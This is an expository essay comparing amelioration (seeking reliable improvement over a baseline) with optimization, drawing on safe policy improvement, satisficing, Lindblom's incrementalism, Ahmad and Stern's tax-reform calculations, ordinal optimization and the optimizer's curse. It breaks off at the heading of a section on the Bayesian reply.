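# Amelioration versus optimization: when to aim at improving a system instead of at the best outcome

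## What distinguishes improving a system from optimizing it

Someone changing a system can look for the best arrangement available or settle for one that is reliably better than the current one. A hospital has this choice when it revises its rule for assigning treatments, as does an engineer who retunes a vehicle's controller. The standard name for the first aim is "optimization". The second has no settled name. Writers in different fields speak of improvement, reform, incrementalism or meliorizing, and "amelioration" is a convenient word for what these have in common.

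The distinction matters because, in practice, people have to estimate how good their options are from models, trials or limited data, and improving a system then requires quite different things of them than optimizing it does. If they knew exactly how good every option was, they could choose the best one, and the distinction would hardly matter.

### The two aims

A chooser picks from a set X of options without knowing J, the function that gives the value J(x) of each option x, for instance the average health of patients under a treatment rule. The baseline b is the option in X that is now in use. In optimization, the chooser seeks an option x* such that J(x*) ≥ J(x) for every x in X. In amelioration, the chooser seeks any option x with J(x) > J(b) and attaches a confidence to the claim that x is better than b. This confidence is usually written 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of error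 that the chooser will tolerate.

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) defines both aims for policies, which are rules that determine what a system does in each situation. The paper's model has a finite number of types of person and a single treatment that each person either receives or does not, such as text messages encouraging vaccination. J is the mean outcome averaged over the types. An optimal policy treats the types whom the treatment helps and not those whom it harms. An improving policy may leave some types unassigned. A baseline policy then determines whether those types are treated, and the completed policy must have a higher J than the baseline alone. The paper uses two baselines, treating everybody and treating nobody, and requires an improvement on each.

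A method might find a better policy by luck, from very few observations, and nobody could rely on it. Their definition of a correct method therefore allows it to abstain, that is, to return no answer. A method is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either abstains or returns a correct answer, whatever the true values are. A sound method also has to abstain when the baseline is already the best option in X, because no option then satisfies J(x) > J(b).

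Other work on learned policies loosens or tightens the inequality. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy "safe" if its true performance is certain to be no worse than the baseline's. The baseline itself meets this condition, so a safe method can always fall back on it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) requires only that J(x) ≥ J(b) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ is a small tolerated loss. A definition in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) is stricter in another respect, requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the old one from every state in which the system may start. A routing policy that saved an hour on trips from nine depots but added ten minutes to trips from a tenth would improve the average and still fail this test.

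In practice, the idea often becomes a rule for adopting changes. The learner in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) computes a lower confidence bound on the performance of a candidate driving policy and adopts the candidate only if that bound exceeds the estimated performance of the current policy. The rule allows for error in the candidate's estimate but not in the current policy's, although both come from the same test data, so it is a little less cautious than it looks.

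### Aim and procedure

Amelioration and optimization differ in what the chooser is aiming for, and both can proceed by small steps. Hill climbing, for example, is a procedure that tries a small change, keeps it if the result is better, and repeats. An engineer who runs it until no further change helps, hoping to have found the best outcome, is optimizing, while one who stops once the system clearly beats the baseline is ameliorating. Petrik and colleagues describe a family of learning algorithms in which each round uses data from the current policy to produce a new one that is guaranteed to perform better. Users repeat these rounds until the policy stops changing, with the aim of optimizing it.

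A large redesign can also aim at improvement rather than the best outcome. In *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of his book *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins recalls that the designers of the first jet engine started with a clean drawing board, and that the jet replaced the propeller because it was superior for most purposes. It did not have to be the best engine possible. Dawkins uses the example to draw a contrast with evolution. He asks what would have happened if engineers had built the jet from a propeller engine one screw at a time, with every intermediate version able to fly and better than the one before, and he doubts that the result would have left the ground.

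### Good enough, nearly best, and better

One aim close to amelioration is satisficing, which means looking for an option that meets an "aspiration level" rather than for the best one. *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1955. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical critique of the idea, illustrates it with Michael Slote's example of selling a house. An optimizer picks the best possible price, while a satisficer stops searching when a price is good enough.

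Suppose the owner already holds a firm offer of 300,000, which is the baseline. An ameliorating owner accepts 320,000. A satisficer whose threshold is 350,000 refuses it, and a satisficer whose threshold is 280,000 might accept 290,000 and end up below the baseline. The two aims are the same only when the threshold equals the baseline.

Approximate optimization, the other concept close to amelioration, accepts anything within a stated distance of the best. In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, the operations researcher Sniedovich quotes a 1973 sketch by M. Benham in which a manager learns that finding the optimum is expensive and says that something within 5 per cent of it will do. The analyst can then use a cheaper search that ignores gains below the necessary margin. Benham thought that whether to call this manager an optimizer or a satisficer was a "ticklish point" but not worth much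 worry. Either way, the manager is not an ameliorator, because the standard is distance from the best rather than improvement on the present plan. If the present plan already achieves 98 per cent of the best possible value, a plan that achieves 96 per cent meets the standard but is worse than the present one. A plan could also double the present plan's value and still be too far from the best to meet the standard.

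| Aim | Accepts option x when | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | J(x) ≥ J(y) for every y in X | every other option |
| Approximate optimization | J(x) ≥ J(x*) − ε | the best value, or a bound on it |
| Satisficing | J(x) ≥ T | a threshold T |
| Amelioration | J(x) > J(b), with confidence 1 − δ | the baseline |

Dawkins objected to "satisficing" because it leaves out competition: an animal that does just enough to stay alive will lose to rivals that do more. He also objected to "optimizing", which suggests the design an unconstrained engineer would choose. "Meliorizing", he wrote, expresses "a sensible middle way between optimizing and satisficing", because natural selection favours the better of the available alternatives and has no foresight. For example, the nerve that runs from a mammal's brain to its larynx passes behind the aorta, which is a long detour in a giraffe.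 As necks lengthened over many generations, each addition to the detour did little harm, whereas rerouting the nerve would have severely disrupted the embryo's development. Dawkins's word thus describes a procedure, local improvement. Since natural selection has no aims, his account neither supports nor undermines amelioration as an aim.

"Amelioration" comes from the Latin *melior*, "better", and the philosophical term, "meliorism", is older than the biological one. William James placed meliorism between optimism and pessimism. He held that the salvation of the world was neither certain nor impossible, and that human effort could affect it. For James and his fellow pragmatist John Dewey, meliorism was the belief that people can make things better, but it offers no rule for choosing between two ways of doing so. Psychologists use "melioration" for a tendency to drift towards whichever activity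 is more rewarding at the moment.

### Choosing when the values are uncertain

Because the chooser does not know J, both aims need a way of handling uncertainty, and decision theory has several. The most familiar is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives the example of a puzzle-solver who can have a 55-move solution for certain or toss a coin for a solution of 10 moves or 90. The gamble has an expected length of 50 moves, so it is better on that measure. A cautious person may still refuse it, and expected utility theory allows for this by letting each person decide how much to value each outcome. With utilities of 1.0 for 10 moves, 0.6 for 55 and 0 for 90, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the certain solution 0.6. The example also shows that a claim of improvement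 covers only what J measures. If the baseline is the 55-move solution and J measures average length, the gamble is certainly an improvement, even though it gives a longer solution half the time.

Often the chooser has no credible probabilities for calculating an average. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) represents the problem as a list of possible "states of nature", one of which is true, and a welfare function that gives the value of each action in each state. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and strictly better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated action, but choosing among the remaining actions is harder.

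In Manski's illustration, the average results of two treatments are known only to lie within certain bounds. For example, the present treatment A might cure between 40 and 60 per cent of patients, and a new treatment B between 30 and 90 per cent. Neither dominates. The maximin rule, which compares only the worst cases, keeps A, since 40 is more than 30. The minimax regret rule, which minimises the largest possible regret, selects B. Regret is how far a choice falls short of a comparison choice, here the best action in the true state. Keeping A could mean up to 50 percentage points fewer cures than switching (if B cures 90 per cent and A only 40), while switching to B could mean at most 30 points fewer than keeping A. If the planner may divide the patients, Manski's formula assigns 62.5 per cent of them to B, which reduces the largest possible regret to just under 19 points. A planner who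 thinks every value within each range is equally likely expects 50 per cent cures from A and 60 from B, and so also switches.

An ameliorator who wants a guarantee of improvement has to keep A, the old treatment, because B may be as much as 30 points worse. Accepting a probabilistic guarantee doesn't help much. If all values within the ranges are equally likely and the two treatments' results are independent, B beats A with probability two thirds, far below the customary 95 per cent. An ameliorator who demands a reliable improvement therefore leaves every patient on A, whereas a planner using minimax regret would move most of them to B on the same evidence.

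Manski would object to the ameliorator's demand for high confidence before leaving the baseline, because it has the same bias as medical trials that favour the existing treatment. Such trials commonly treat the existing treatment as the hypothesis to overturn, allow a 5 per cent chance of wrongly abandoning it, and accept a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly keeping it. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov argued in 2016 that nothing in the theory of testing justifies this imbalance, and that the procedure ignores how much patients lose by each kind of error. The usual defence is practical. Petrik and colleagues observe that using an untested policy is risky for a business or a hospital, and that the manager responsible will not normally permit it without some assurance about how it compares with current practice. Whether that caution is justified depends on how much harm a bad change would do and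 how easily the manager could reverse it.

Optimizers face a difficulty here too. Manski points out that when several actions are undominated, no one can assert that any of them is optimal, only that a choice is reasonable by some criterion. Robust satisficing, which *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) assesses as a norm for long-term policy, is another candidate criterion. People therefore maximize a criterion of their own choosing under uncertainty, and one might suspect that amelioration is just another such criterion.

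### The objection that every aim is optimization

Sniedovich presses that suspicion against satisficing. His "fundamental theorem" states that any satisficing problem can be reformulated as an equivalent optimization problem. The proof defines a function f that equals 1 for every option that meets the constraints and 0 for every other option, so an option maximizes f exactly when it meets the constraints. The same method applies to amelioration. If f(x) = 1 when J(x) > J(b) and 0 otherwise, searching for an improvement means maximizing f.

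The proof has a small gap. If no option meets the constraints, f is 0 everywhere, so every option maximizes f but none is a solution. This is a technicality for satisficing, but in amelioration it happens when the baseline is already the best, and a chooser who only maximized f could then replace a good system with a bad one. Checking that the maximum is 1 fixes the gap, and the objection still holds.

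Aiming for an improvement can itself be represented as optimizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard result that, for a finite set of options, any complete ranking without cycles can be represented as the maximization of some utility function. This includes a ranking with just two grades, "better than the baseline" and "not better". Petrik and colleagues also compute improvements by optimizing. They consider every model of the system consistent with the known accuracy of their estimates, and look for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline across those models is as large as possible.

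All this is correct, but it settles less than Sniedovich supposes. The chooser knows the highest possible value of f in advance, which is generally not true of J. Once an option scores 1, no fact about the untried options can matter, whereas establishing that an option maximizes J requires knowing something about all the others. Bastani and colleagues make this difference precise for their policies. Some types of person may respond to treatment so weakly that only a very large sample would show whether it helps or harms them. An optimal policy has to get these types right, but an improving policy can leave them to the baseline, so finding the optimum takes strictly more data.

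Improvement and optimization also offer different guarantees. Petrik and colleagues compare their method with treating the estimated model as accurate and maximizing within it. For that approach, they can bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the true optimum, but they cannot guarantee that it performs at least as well as the baseline. Their own method guarantees this, and its bound on the shortfall from the optimum is never larger than the baseline's own shortfall. A manager who hears only that a new policy is "near-optimal" still does not know whether to install it, because it could perform worse than the current one.

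Improving a system also differs from optimizing it in when the solver can stop. A solver who has a 55-move solution and wants only a better one can stop at the first path of 54 moves. Hansson and Mayer note that an algorithm that guarantees a shortest path must also verify that no shorter one exists, which typically takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They partly agree with Sniedovich, since they propose to count computing time among the attributes of a solution, so that a quick and slightly long path can be "optimal" in the wider sense. But they then show that nobody can guarantee this wider optimum either, because the time spent verifying a solution counts against it, and the verified solution is then no longer the best.

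Sniedovich has another argument that doesn't depend on the rewriting. He asks why anyone should accept 4.25 per cent on a bank deposit when 4.75 per cent is available, and he accuses his opponents of confusing the desirability of the best with the difficulty of obtaining it. He is right about the deposit. Banks publish their rates, comparing them takes almost no effort, and a saver who stopped at the first improvement would lose half a percentage point for no reason. The case for amelioration therefore has to rest on how much harder it is to identify the best option than a better one.

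## Theory: finding something better takes less knowledge than finding the best

The argument that people can find an improvement without knowing the ideal began in political theorists' disputes about how far a government could plan a society. Economists and engineers later worked out what a reformer has to measure and what can stay unknown.

### Piecemeal engineering and muddling through

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint of the ideal one, and recommended "piecemeal engineering" instead. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst existing evils and tries to remove them, with or without a picture of the ideal society. Popper thought reformers could design a single institution, such as unemployment insurance, with some confidence, and could correct it without great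 damage if it failed. He thought nobody could judge a plan for the whole of society, because the necessary experience would have to come from reforming institutions one at a time. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he added that someone who changes many things at once cannot tell which change caused which result.

Popper's argument assumes that people can recognise an evil and agree that removing it would be an improvement. He thought this much easier than agreeing on an ideal. He is probably right about famine or mass unemployment, but reformers of divorce law may disagree as much about what counts as an evil as about the ideal.

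Popper's reformers lack facts, but Herbert Simon argued in his 1955 paper "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" that even people who have the facts may be unable to work out what is best. Chess players know all the rules, but a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁸ lines of play, or more than 650 billion. Simon's answer was satisficing, which doesn't require a complete list of options or an exact value for any of them. Amelioration doesn't require these either, though deciding whether an option beats the baseline may still take a lot of calculation.

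The political economist Charles Lindblom applied both points to government in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. To be comprehensive, the administrator would have to list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and decide how much of each is worth how much of every other. The administrator would then list all possible policies, including abolishing market prices and abolishing all public controls, use economic theory to compare them, and choose the one that achieves the most. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a large problem.

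His alternative was the method of "successive limited comparisons". The administrator starts with one main goal, keeping prices level. He also considers one or two others, such as employment, and disregards the rest. He then lists the few policies that occur to him, most of them small departures from the present one, and predicts their effects from past experience with similar small steps. The policies offer different combinations of price stability and employment, and he decides how much of one to give up for the other only when he chooses a policy. He expects the policy to partly fail, and he repeats these steps after it is in force.

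The method requires less knowledge because the administrator examines only the differences between policies. Suppose policies X and Y are expected to achieve the same results on five objectives, but X offers slightly more of a sixth and Y slightly more of a seventh. The administrator has to decide only whether the extra amount of the sixth is worth giving up the extra amount of the seventh. He doesn't need a general ranking of all seven objectives or a theory of the effects that X and Y have in common.

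However, Lindblom's test of a good policy was agreement rather than improvement. *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* (Cox, 2019) summarises the test as whether people would agree to the policy, possibly for conflicting private reasons. People can agree to a change that makes things worse, especially for those who take no part in the decision. Lindblom's answer, according to *Assessing incrementalism*, was that every important interest has a "watchdog" who will object if a policy neglects it. It is doubtful that children, foreigners and future generations all have one.

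Lindblom restated his argument in 1979 in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", where he separated the size of a political step from the kind of analysis behind it. The simplest incremental analysis considers only options that differ a little from the present policy. "Disjointed incrementalism" adds further simplifications, including attending to ills instead of ideals, learning by trial and error, and dividing the analysis among many participants. He argued that every analysis of a complex problem is incomplete, so analysts do better to choose what to leave out than to aim at completeness and leave things out by accident. He also argued that change by small steps can be fast, because a government that takes many of them in quick succession can change more than one that attempts a rare large reform. He conceded that the participants in the analysis have very unequal power.

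### Which way to move a tax

Lindblom gave no method for calculating whether a small change would help, but economists who study taxation have one. *On the direction of tax reform* (Guesnerie, 1977) began this work, and *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes* (Ahmad and Stern, 1984) put it in a form that a finance ministry could use. *Tax Reform Income Distribution, Government Revenue and Planning* (Stern, 1983) distinguishes reform, which means moving from a particular starting point, from optimality, which means searching for the best policy wherever one starts.

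Suppose that a government needs a fixed revenue and can slightly change the taxes on several goods. For each good i, Ahmad and Stern calculate λᵢ, the loss of social welfare from raising one more rupee by taxing that good. If λᵢ is larger than λⱼ, the government can cut the tax on good i by enough to lose one rupee and raise the tax on good j by enough to gain one. Revenue stays the same and welfare rises. On the assumption that sellers pass taxes on to consumers in full, the formula is:

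λᵢ = Σₕ βₕ xᵢₕ / (Xᵢ + Σₖ tₖ ∂Xₖ/∂tᵢ)

Here xᵢₕ is the amount of good i that household h buys, Xᵢ is the total all households buy, tₖ is the tax on good k, and βₕ is the value the planner puts on an extra rupee for household h. The numerator measures the harm that a small tax increase does to households. The denominator measures the extra revenue, which is the added tax on present purchases plus whatever the government gains or loses as people change what they buy.

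The formula contains no utility functions because the change is small. A household that buys 10 kilos of sugar loses about 10 paise when the price rises by one paisa a kilo, and what it saves by buying slightly less sugar is negligible. If the price rose by 5 rupees and the household cut its purchases to 6 kilos, it would lose between 30 and 50 rupees, and the planner would need to know the household's demand at the prices in between to calculate the exact loss. Computing the optimal taxes involves large changes of this kind for every household and every good.

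| What the planner needs to know | To find an improving direction | To compute the optimal taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Household purchases | Survey records at present prices | Predictions at prices far from present ones |
| Response of demand to taxes | Totals for all households, at present prices | Each household's response, over a wide range of prices |
| Household utility functions | Nothing | Their full form |
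| Value of an extra rupee to each household | At present living standards | At the living standards that the new taxes would produce |

The predictions are the weak point. Ahmad and Stern note that statistical models of demand usually fit individual households poorly, so a planner who relies on predicted purchases discards much of what the surveys recorded. They also report Guesnerie's remark that optimal taxes depend on derivatives of every order of the utility functions, while directions of reform depend only on derivatives up to the second order. Economists can estimate the higher derivatives least well, and in practice they rely on the mathematical form they choose for the demand equations instead of evidence about those derivatives.

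Even the smaller task took a lot of work in their Indian calculation for 1979–80. They estimated taxes for 89 groups of commodities by tracing taxes on inputs through to final prices. But they had estimates of how demand responds to prices for only nine groups, so they merged the 89 into nine. The latest survey of household spending dated from 1973–74, so they scaled it to match the later totals.

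Across all nine expenditure groups in Ahmad and Stern's figures, raising one more rupee from cereals cost households a total of 1.03 rupees, and raising it from clothing cost them 1.25. A planner who valued every rupee equally would therefore shift taxes from clothing, which was heavily taxed, to cereals, which the government subsidised. But this shift would hurt the seven poorer groups and benefit the two richest. When Ahmad and Stern halved the value of an extra rupee for each doubling of a household's spending per head, cereals became the second most harmful good to tax and clothing the third least harmful, so the recommendation reversed. The local method reduces what a planner has to know about the economy, but the planner still has to decide whose gains matter most.

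One way to avoid that decision is to accept only Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. The Minkowski–Farkas lemma, a theorem on linear inequalities, implies that either some small change in taxes raises revenue without hurting any household, or there are non-negative weights on households for which the present taxes satisfy the conditions for an optimum, but not both. Ahmad and Stern looked for such weights in the Indian data and found only a solution with negative ones, including a large negative weight on the poorest group. They could therefore conclude that the taxes were "not optimum by anybody's standards" without knowing what the optimal taxes were.

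They then searched for the best small change, letting the revenue from each tax rise or fall by at most one rupee. Increasing taxes on cereals, milk and some other goods and cutting them on sugar, clothing, fuel and others raised 0.32 rupees and left none of the nine household groups worse off. With 28 groups, the gain fell to 0.21 rupees because more groups had to be left no worse off. Dividing households into still finer groups could eliminate the gain.

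The result was also sensitive to the tax estimates. When Ahmad and Stern replaced these with a single uniform rate that raised the same revenue, the Pareto improvement disappeared, even though their estimates of how revenue responds to each tax changed by at most 14 per cent. They thought it unlikely that Indian taxes were uniform, but they could not easily attach standard errors to the tax estimates, so they had a direction of improvement but no figure for the confidence 1 − δ that an ameliorator wants. *The Reform and Design of Commodity Taxes*, a later study of marginal reform with Indian data, found that the Pareto-improving direction also depends on what one assumes about tax evasion. A claim of improvement can therefore be wrong even though it needs fewer estimates than a claim of optimality.

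Other results extend the approach beyond commodity taxes with fixed revenue. *Financing Public Goods with Commodity Taxes* (Guesnerie 1979) characterises the directions of Pareto improvement when commodity taxes pay for a public good. For income taxes, *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit* (Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen 2023) proves that if changing the rates in one or two income brackets cannot produce a Pareto improvement, no continuous direction of reform can. The search for a direction can therefore be limited to changes in one or two brackets, which makes it much shorter.

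A government can know which direction to move in without knowing how far to go, and it can do harm by going too far. *Tax reform from the gradient projection viewpoint* (Tirole and Guesnerie, 1981) analyses a government that keeps making small improving changes. Welfare rises continuously until the government reaches the best position nearby, though a better one may exist elsewhere. Stern gives two practical reasons for studying reform anyway: large changes have costs of their own, and economists who speak of optimality risk being dismissed as ivory-tower academics.

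### Ranking designs without measuring them

Engineers face the same problem when they can evaluate a design only by simulating it. A factory may have thousands of possible layouts, and each run of the simulation gives a different output because machines break down at random. The control engineer Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues developed "ordinal optimization" for such problems from 1992 onwards. The method, described in Ho, Zhao and Jia's *Ordinal Optimization: Soft Optimization for Hard Problems*, ranks designs instead of estimating their values, and aims to find one that is probably good enough rather than certainly the best.

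The chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* illustrates the first idea with two boxes that look the same. Almost anyone who holds one in each hand can tell which is heavier, even if the difference is slight, but few people can say how much heavier it is.

Similarly, finding out which of two simulated layouts is better takes far fewer runs than measuring how much better it is. If one layout produces an average of 104 units a day and the other 100, and a simulated day's output has a standard deviation of 10, then the difference between their averages over n independent runs of each has a mean of 4 and a standard error of 10 × √(2/n). With 34 runs of each layout, an engineer has a 95 per cent chance of ranking them correctly, and with 68 runs, a 99 per cent chance. Estimating the gain to within a tenth, or 0.4 units, with 95 per cent confidence takes about 4,800 runs of each. The probability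 of a wrong ranking falls exponentially as n increases, while the error in the estimated gain falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

Ranking loses this advantage when the designs are nearly equal. If the layouts differed by 0.4 units instead of 4, even ranking them correctly 95 per cent of the time would take about 3,400 runs. An engineer who wants the best layout has to tell such close layouts apart, since the runner-up may be that close. One who wants a clear improvement doesn't have to, just as Bastani and colleagues' improving policies keep the baseline for types of people who respond weakly.

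The second idea, relaxing the goal, has a larger effect. Suppose an engineer picks 50 of 1,000 designs at random. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of missing the top 50, so the chance that all of them miss is about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 per cent. The engineer therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of having picked at least one of the top 50 before running any simulation. The chance of having picked the single best design is only 5 per cent, and raising it to 92 per cent would require picking 920 designs.

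Aiming for one of the top 50 designs is approximate optimization, so a design that qualifies may still be worse than the present one. But the same arithmetic works for amelioration if the engineer counts the designs that beat the baseline. If a share p of all designs beats it, n random picks include at least one better design with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 per cent, 59 picks give a 95 per cent chance of finding an improvement, however many designs there are. When only one design in a thousand is better, the same chance takes about 3,000 picks from a large set. Finding an improvement is therefore easy when the baseline is poor and gets harder as the baseline improves. When only one design beats the baseline, finding an improvement is the same as finding the best design.

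Even when the picked designs include a better one, it still has to be identified. Ordinal optimization runs a quick, crude simulation of every picked design, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and runs more computationally demanding simulations only on those. The crude simulation only has to rank most of the good designs above most of the bad ones. If it systematically ranks the wrong kind of design too highly, running it more times will not help.

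### Whether a comparison needs the ideal

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar claim about justice in "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006) and *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, had tried to describe a perfectly just society. Sen argued that such a description is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two real arrangements is more just. People can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. Knowing the ideal may not help either, because options can differ from it in several ways. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

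The first part of this is logically correct, since J(x) > J(b) compares two options without reference to x*. But in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons used the same image to defend Rawls. Climbers heading for the highest mountain care less about which of two lower peaks is higher than about which is on a good route to the top. Similarly, a reform can make a society more just today and still make full justice harder to reach.

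Suppose the present arrangement is worth 10. Reform A would raise this to 14 but create a powerful group that blocks all further change. Reform B would raise it only to 12 but make possible a later reform worth 20. A reformer who compares only immediate results would choose A and end up worse off than with B.

Simmons's objection shows that J has to count what a step makes possible later, but not that the reformer has to know the ideal. To prefer B, the reformer needs to know that it leads to the arrangement worth 20. A perfect society worth 100 that neither reform can reach doesn't affect the choice. Sen's mountains make the comparison look too easy, however, because the value of a reform, unlike a mountain's height, often depends on what people do next. Comparing two reforms may therefore require forecasts several steps ahead. The saving in knowledge is greatest when people can easily undo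 a step or when it has little effect on their later choices.

### Small steps that reach the optimum

Cox argues that Lindblom was wrong to contrast muddling through with optimization, because a sequence of small corrections can end at the optimum. The argument uses a standard way of counting later consequences from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

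One of his examples is Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate Q(a, s) of the value of taking action a in situation s and acting optimally ever after. It may begin with random guesses. After each action it compares the reward it received, together with its estimate of what the new situation is worth, with what it had expected, and corrects Q(a, s) by a fraction of the difference:

Q(a, s) ← Q(a, s) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′, s′) − Q(a, s)]

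Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. In many settings the estimates converge to the true values, and choosing the action with the highest estimate is then the optimal policy. The program does not need to know at the start how its actions affect rewards. Policy gradient algorithms, a related family of methods, adjust the policy directly in small steps. Cox reports that for large classes of problems they also reach the policy that classical optimization would have found.

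Cox says this requires a small enough learning rate and a system with no irreversible choices or fatal outcomes that would prevent further exploration. The learner also needs accurate feedback on each action and has to keep experimenting, or it may settle on an inferior policy. Cox doubts that public bodies usually meet the last two conditions. They often change policies without predicting the results or measuring them afterwards, and officials may respond to disappointing returns by committing more money to the same course. He also describes "policy churn", in which governments replace a policy before anyone has evaluated it. His remedies include randomized trials, limits on the size and speed of changes, and separating those who choose a policy from those who judge its results.

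His argument does show that small steps are compatible with optimization, as we would expect if small steps are a procedure and optimization is an aim, but it does not show that finding the optimum takes as little knowledge as finding an improvement. A Q-learner starts with no knowledge and eventually learns the value of every action in every situation, and the standard proof of convergence requires it to try each action in each situation infinitely many times. The program acquires the knowledge that Lindblom's administrator lacked through a very large number of trials.

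Some of those trials will be worse than the baseline. Thompson sampling, a common method of exploration, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. If a hospital using this method thought a new treatment had a 20 per cent chance of being better than the old one, it would give the new treatment to about 20 per cent of patients. This can be the right way to find the better treatment eventually, but an ameliorator who wants to be confident in each change before making it would refuse. Control engineers have more cautious procedures that accept only changes that improve on the present policy.

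Cox is optimistic about applying these lessons to social policy. He cites drone swarms, rescue robots and simulated battles in which groups of learning agents have solved hard coordination problems, and argues that many of the differences between these and public policy are of scale rather than kind. He is answering the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who in 1973 called policy problems "wicked" and denied that they have optimal solutions. But Rittel and Webber also held that each attempt at a wicked problem permanently changes the situation, leaving no chance to learn by trial and error. Where they are right about that, the convergence results don't apply, and Popper's advice to start with changes small enough to correct is also hard to follow.

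## Theory: why errors in the estimates count against seeking the maximum

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, because an option can rank first partly through an error in its favor. This happens even when each estimate is right on average, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. This is an argument for amelioration that doesn't depend on how difficult or expensive it is to acquire knowledge.

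### The optimizer's curse

The effect got its name from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose each option has a true value μ and an estimate V, which equals μ plus an error that averages zero. Let c be the option with the highest estimate, which the chooser adopts, and let t be the option that is truly best. Then:

E[V(c)] ≥ E[V(t)] = μ(t) ≥ E[μ(c)]

V(c) is at least as high as V(t) because c has the highest estimate. V(t) equals μ(t) on average because nobody selected t for its estimate, and μ(t) is at least as high as μ(c) because t is the best option. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value on average, and Smith and Winkler call the difference the "expected disappointment".

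They illustrate it with three options that are all worth 0, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment rises to 1.87 standard deviations with 20 such options and to 3.24 with 1,000.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected an error in their original simulation. When the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. In that case the chooser picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, so someone can usually be right about which option is best and still regularly overrate it.

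Overestimating the chosen option does no harm if correcting the estimate would not change the choice. Among options that are equally hard to measure and otherwise alike, the one with the highest estimate is still the most likely to be best, however inflated that estimate is. The curse leads to bad choices when people know some options much better than others, and they usually know the baseline best because they have watched it work.

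Suppose long use has shown that the baseline is worth 10, and that each of 20 alternatives is really worth 9. The chooser measures each alternative once, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. The highest of the 20 estimates averages 9 + 1.87 × 2, or about 12.7, and the chance that all 20 fall below 10 is less than one in a thousand. A chooser who takes the estimates at face value and picks the highest will therefore almost always abandon the baseline, expecting to gain about 2.7 but actually losing 1. Adding more alternatives of the same kind raises the gain the chooser expects, to about 4 with 100 of them, but the actual loss is still 1.

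*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decision rules that analysts fit to data, where the options are all the possible settings of the rule rather than a short list. If an analyst chooses the settings that would have performed best on past data, that performance overstates, on average, how well the rule will perform on new data. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it also affects investors who set portfolio weights by maximizing estimated returns.

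### A test against the baseline, and what it costs

An ameliorator would adopt an alternative only after ruling out, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is worth 10 or less. For a single alternative, the estimate would have to exceed 10 by 1.64 standard deviations, a threshold of 13.3. With 20 alternatives this threshold is too low, because if all 20 were worth exactly 10, at least one would pass by luck 64 per cent of the time. To keep the overall chance of error at 5 per cent, each alternative can have only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck, which raises the threshold to about 15.6. In the case above, where every alternative is worth 9, the ameliorator then makes a harmful change only about 1 per cent of the time.

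However, good alternatives often fail too. One truly worth 13, a large improvement, passes only about 10 per cent of the time.

The cautious test can do worse on average than naive maximizing. Suppose one of the 20 alternatives is worth 13 and the other 19 are worth 9. The maximizer picks the good one about 56 per cent of the time and averages 11.2, while the ameliorator mostly stays with the baseline and averages 10.3. Taking the highest estimate at face value gives the higher average if the list is much more likely than not to contain such an alternative. The ameliorator's test does better when good alternatives are rare, or when a harmful change would do much more harm than a missed improvement.

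Measuring each alternative 16 times removes most of this conflict. The standard deviation of the averages falls from 2 to 0.5 and the bar falls to 11.4, so an alternative worth 13 passes more than 99 per cent of the time. But this takes 320 measurements instead of 20.

An ameliorator can take fewer measurements by using one set to select alternatives and another to evaluate them. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on large-scale online experiments at Meta, trace the problem to using the same experiments to select and evaluate treatments. An ameliorator could measure all 20 alternatives once, keep the five with the highest estimates, and judge each of those only on 16 fresh measurements. The fresh measurements are not biased by the earlier selection, and with only five comparisons the bar is about 11.2. This plan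 takes 100 measurements and adopts the alternative worth 13 almost 90 per cent of the time.

### The Bayesian reply

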